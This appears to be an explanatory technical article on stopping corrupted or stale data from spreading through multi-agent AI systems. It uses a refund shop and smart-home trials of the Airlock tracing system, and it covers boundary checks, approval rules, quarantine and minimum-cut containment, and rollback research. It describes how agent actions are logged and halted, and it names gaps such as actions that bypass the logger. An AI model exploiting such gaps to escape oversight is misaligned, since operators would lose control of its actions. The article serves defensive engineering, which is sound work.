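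*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a wrong value can spread before an alert. In one test, after a smart-home assistant had run on a corrupted schedule for 15 seconds, the error had reached 15 of 81 tasks and the assistant had sent a lamp 7 wrong commands, with 13 more to come. Emptying the queue of pending actions would have done little, because agents had issued only 1 of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable, and the other 75 would come from work that hadn't started.

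### Checks at the boundaries

A wrong value is easiest to stop before another agent reads it. The table lists checks the shop could make when data passes from a tool to an agent, or just before money moves.

| Check | Silent failures it can catch | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema: right fields and types | A number where the status should be | Any well-formed false value | Almost none |
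| Range: possible values and counts | A delivery dated before dispatch; a file with half its rows missing | "In transit" for a parcel that has arrived | A few lines of code; some false alarms |
| Freshness: age of the data | A carrier feed that has stopped | A recent status that is wrong | The tool must supply the time of the last update |
| Independent source | Most false values | Errors that both sources share | A second service, or five minutes of staff time per claim |
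| Approval before an irreversible action | Whatever the approver can verify | Everything else | Staff time and delay |

The first three checks are quick enough to run on every reply. The freshness check must use the carrier's own update time, because a server may stamp an old status with the time of its reply.

An independent source has to get its data by another route, because a second tracking service that buys the same carrier's feed would show the same false status. Staff don't have time to look up all 200 claims a day on the carrier's website, but checking ten at random takes only 50 minutes. If a quarter of the statuses are false, there is about a 95% chance that the ten include at least one false status. If only one in a hundred is false, the chance falls to about 10%.

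*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends deciding which actions need approval by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Rules block the dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The sorting matters because people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex. The shop could block refunds larger than the customer's payment, allow small ones that don't rely on a parcel's status, and send the rest to staff. The approver needs to see the carrier's record, because the agent's summary would repeat the false status.

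### How Airlock traces and contains an error

Once a wrong value gets past these checks, the team has to find out which agents have used it. Zhan and colleagues examined seven agent frameworks and protocols, including LangGraph and MCP, and found that none tracks which agents have used a faulty output. They built a system called Airlock that does track this.

Airlock starts with a record of what each agent read. Every machine runs a program that handles and logs all of its agents' messages, reads, writes and outside actions. The agents can't easily bypass this program because they hold no device credentials. A central coordinator joins the logs into a graph, with an arrow from each output to whatever read it. Each version of an output has its own identifier, so agents that read the wrong version can be distinguished from those that read a corrected one. Arrows also join successive turns of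 a conversation, since a later turn can draw on what an earlier one left in memory. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, Airlock treats everything the agent received as used.

When an alert names a faulty item, Airlock follows the arrows forward. It treats *v* as tainted if *v* is the flagged item, or if *v* read some tainted item *u* and

time when *u* became tainted ≤ time when *v* read *u*

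So an agent that read the planner's notes on Monday isn't suspect because the planner picked up bad data on Tuesday.

By default, Airlock then quarantines everything tainted. It pauses the affected agents, blocks their outgoing actions and holds their outputs, while all other work continues.

Quarantine also stops harmless work by affected agents, so Airlock has an optional second mode, a minimum cut. The operator marks some actions as protected, such as commands to devices. Airlock has a set of switches that can pause an agent, withdraw one permission or hold one message, and each switch *a* has a cost *c*(*a*), an estimate of the healthy work it would stop. Airlock looks for the set *C* with the lowest total cost,

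minimize Σ *c*(*a*) over all *a* in *C*,

that leaves no path from a tainted agent to a protected action. A switch counts only if it can act in time:

now + 0.05 seconds + *L* < *d*

Here *L* is the time allowed for a command to take effect on the relevant machine, 0.4 seconds by default, and *d* is the earliest time the harmful action could happen. When the researchers delayed control messages by four seconds, a version without this condition let a harmful action through in 1 of 12 runs, while the full version let none through.

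Finding the least disruptive set of switches is intractable in general, but it is easy when the switches on each agent nest, meaning that a stronger switch blocks everything a weaker one does. Switches usually nest in this way; pausing an agent, for example, also blocks everything that withdrawing one of its permissions would block. When they nest, a standard maximum-flow calculation finds the set in a few hundredths of a millisecond.

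Agents keep working meanwhile, so Airlock may at first place more holds than it needs. Once every machine has confirmed its holds and sent its log up to that point, Airlock lifts the unnecessary holds. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted protected action can occur after the confirmation if the alert named the true source and every action goes through the logging program.

### The smart-home case

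The smart home has three agents. A planner issues a device schedule once, at the start. An assistant answers residents' questions, switches a desk lamp, and keeps a shared memory across its turns. An automation agent runs two other devices without reading the schedule. The researchers corrupted an entry in the schedule and raised the alert 15 seconds after the assistant had begun work. The table shows per-run averages for the period after the alert.

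| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Replies based on the bad schedule | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the source did not help, because the schedule was already in the assistant's memory. Stopping the team protected the lamp by shutting the assistant down. Quarantine did the same, so this case shows the weakness of the cruder controls more clearly than the value of tracing. The minimum cut withdrew only the permission to use the lamp and let the assistant keep replying, but none of its replies was correct, and residents might have preferred no replies at all.

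The ranking reversed when the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule. Blocking the planner's output was then enough, and the assistant answered all 45 questions correctly. Airlock placed its hold before the read in only one of five runs, and the assistant averaged 9 correct answers.

The minimum cut did better in a larger trial with real lamps, where agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar containing one corrupted booking. The model that read the booking accepted it in every run, whether it was a small open-weight model or Claude Opus 5.5. Without containment, 20 runs with the cloud models and Gemma 4 produced 75 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert, compared with none under Airlock. When the error entered at the top-level planner, quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the cut allowed five correct answers.

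### Wider results and limits

Zhan and colleagues also ran 54 trials on seven-agent workflows, with simple programs in place of language models. Both modes of Airlock prevented every harmful action after the alert. Quarantine preserved a median of 83% of the healthy work at risk, and the cut preserved 100%. Stopping everything downstream of the faulty agent was equally safe but preserved only 38%, and stopping the faulty agent's team was safe in only 15 trials. The gap between quarantine and the cut could have been chance in these trials, but not in ten further runs where tainted agents kept launching new tasks. In those runs, the cut preserved all the healthy work and quarantine preserved 54%. Most teams could reasonably begin with quarantine, which is simpler and needs about half as many control messages.

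The biggest limitation of these tests is that they supplied the alert to Airlock. Its own detectors flag agents that exceed their permissions or time limits, so a false parcel status alone would not trigger them. In all 36 runs where the alert named only a symptom, Airlock ranked the symptom as the most likely source and the true source second. In one workflow, Airlock missed other affected branches every time it started from the symptom.

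Airlock can't detect an action that bypasses its logging program. It also can't undo actions that have already happened, so it can't reverse the first 7 lamp commands, and it doesn't remove wrong data from agents' memories. With 63 agents, the logs reached the coordinator tens of seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs had no harmful actions after the alert.

Airlock can also flag too much. In a trial where three coding agents revised a document, it marked 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as tainted because of three pieces of outdated text. It also treated agents as suspect if they read a tainted entry to repair it. A team needs a way to mark repaired entries as clean.

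The refund shop handles about 42 requests an hour, so an ordinary database could hold its record and nobody would need to calculate a minimum cut. The shop's problem is that the alert may come a day late.

### Rollback and replay

Containment leaves wrong conclusions in place. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) lists four ways for a system to recover: retracting invalid results, replaying the computation, compensating for effects in the outside world, or continuing along a different path.

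*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, June 2025) presents an early design. The system logs each operation as incomplete before it starts and as complete when it ends, and after a crash it repeats only the incomplete ones. This works for interruptions, but an agent that reads a false status has completed the operation, so the system would not repeat it. SAFEFLOW also keeps a graph of which steps depend on which, and when one fails it tells the later ones to halt, retry or replan. This might work for a false status that somebody had reported, but the published tests cover deceptive screens and conflicts over shared resources, not the recall of wrong data. A language model also has to approve data from less trusted sources before an agent acts on it, but it checks for malicious, irrelevant or private content, and a false status such as "in transit" fits none of these categories.

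Later work shows that rolling back a step can be unsafe once other steps have used its output. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that proposes meeting times from an out-of-date calendar and then sends invitations. Software can easily undo and rerun the first step, but the invitations already sent may refer to a time that is not on the new list. DART therefore allows a step to be rolled back only if no finished work depends on its output and no irreversible effect prevents it. In 47 test cases, it allowed 35 rollbacks, all of them safe, and blocked the other 12 with good reason. It acts only on visible failures, so someone else must find the silent ones.

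*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by holding irreversible actions until a group of related steps has finished. In 500 trials where an email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none. Undoing steps afterwards let out 400 emails, and returning to a checkpoint and rerunning let out 200. Atomix's protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers labelled the email as reversible, 300 got out. A stand-in for SAFEFLOW's locks, log and rollback also stopped all 500, but in a harsher test with a 30% fault rate, it finished only 24% of runs cleanly, compared with 65% for Atomix. Atomix also cancels a group of steps if another group has since updated something it read. This wouldn't catch the shop's old statuses, because nothing has updated them, but Atomix can run a custom check before releasing an action, and that check could test whether the data is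 fresh.

*Always-On Agents* (June 2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any rollback, and that none reported how well recovery worked after corruption. Wang, Yu and colleagues measured this in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (August 2026). Their method starts from a memory known to be faulty and traces what it influenced. It keeps conclusions that have other support and recomputes the rest if the final answer depends on them. With GPT-4o, an old model, the method corrected 85.3% of 150 failed tasks, compared with 77.3% when a language model chose what to repair.

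When the researchers reran the last request with the repaired memory, the failure returned in 26.6% of corrected cases, and in 78.1% of those caused by out-of-date information. Recomputing almost everything cut the overall rate to 7.1% but took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7.

Selective replay requires good records. In a ten-step workflow, *REVISE* (2026) needed 4.4 model calls on average to recover, compared with 10 for a full restart. In all 48 cases without detailed records of data use, it did no better than restarting. Restarting is also risky because it can repeat actions in the outside world. When Zhan and colleagues used LangGraph to return to a checkpoint and rerun the work, it repeated 25 such actions.

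### One day of stale shipment data

Suppose the carrier's feed stops at 9 a.m. on Monday and an employee notices at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. By then the decision agent has used old statuses in 200 claims, 50 of them for parcels that have arrived. The shop has begun to hold any refund that relies on a parcel's status for 12 hours before paying it. It also records what each agent reads. All the details are invented, and these are the entries for one claim:

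| Time | Agent | Read | Wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 22:14 | Decision agent | Order 5120; "in transit", last updated Monday 08:40 | Approval 881 |
| Monday 22:15 | Payment agent | Approval 881 | Refund 881, due Tuesday 10:15 |

The shop should hold the unpaid refunds before investigating, because one falls due about every ten minutes. New claims that need a parcel's status can wait, or staff can check the carrier's website. The shop can then search the record for every decision since the feed stopped that used a status from the tracking server.

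| Claims that used an old status | Number | What to do | Result with current data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused because the order was too old | 30 | Keep the decision | No change |
| Customer told to wait for the parcel | 20 | Recompute | 5 parcels are lost; the shop pays the $200 it owes |
| Refund approved but unpaid | 75 | Hold, then recompute | 50 go out; 25 cancelled, saving $1,000 |
| Refund paid | 75 | Recompute, then correct | 50 were right; 25 were wrong, at a cost of $1,000 |

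The shop should keep a decision only if it would have been the same without the parcel's status. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* uses a more lenient rule that keeps any conclusion with at least one sound source. Under that rule, the shop would keep its wrong approvals, because each also cites a genuine order record.

To recompute a claim, the decision agent should use the customer's original email and a current status, without the notes it made on Monday. It should produce only a new verdict, because running the payment step again might give customers a second refund.

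Staff should first confirm with the payment service that the 25 wrong payments went out. They can then ask the customers for the money back, though a manager may well decide that $40 isn't worth an argument. Either way, the shop should correct its claim history, because the decision agent consults it and would otherwise treat these parcels as lost.

If the employee had switched off the tracking server and done nothing else, the 25 wrong refunds in the queue would have gone out. Stopping the whole pipeline would have held them back but delayed about 33 unrelated requests an hour. Rerunning the whole day would have meant processing 1,000 requests when only 170 needed to be reconsidered.

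### Signs of bad work

The clearest sign that a shop can't contain wrong data is that nobody can say what each agent read. A reviewer can check this by picking one parcel status from last week and asking which decisions used it and what happened next. If staff can only list everything that ran in the same hour, the shop would have to hold or recheck all of it if that status turned out to be wrong.

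Staff will hesitate to press a stop button that halts everything when they only suspect a problem, because a false alarm would stop 1,000 requests a day. By the time they are certain, the refunds will have been paid. The reviewer should ask when someone last pressed the button and who is allowed to press it at 3 a.m. Staff would hesitate much less to press a button that holds only refunds based on parcel status.

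Approval records deserve a look as well. An employee who approves every refund within a few seconds isn't checking the carrier's website.

The team should also have rehearsed recalling wrong data. The reviewer can plant a false status in an isolated copy of the system, wait a few hours, and raise the alarm. The reviewer can then count how many wrong refunds still go out and how many unrelated requests the response delays.
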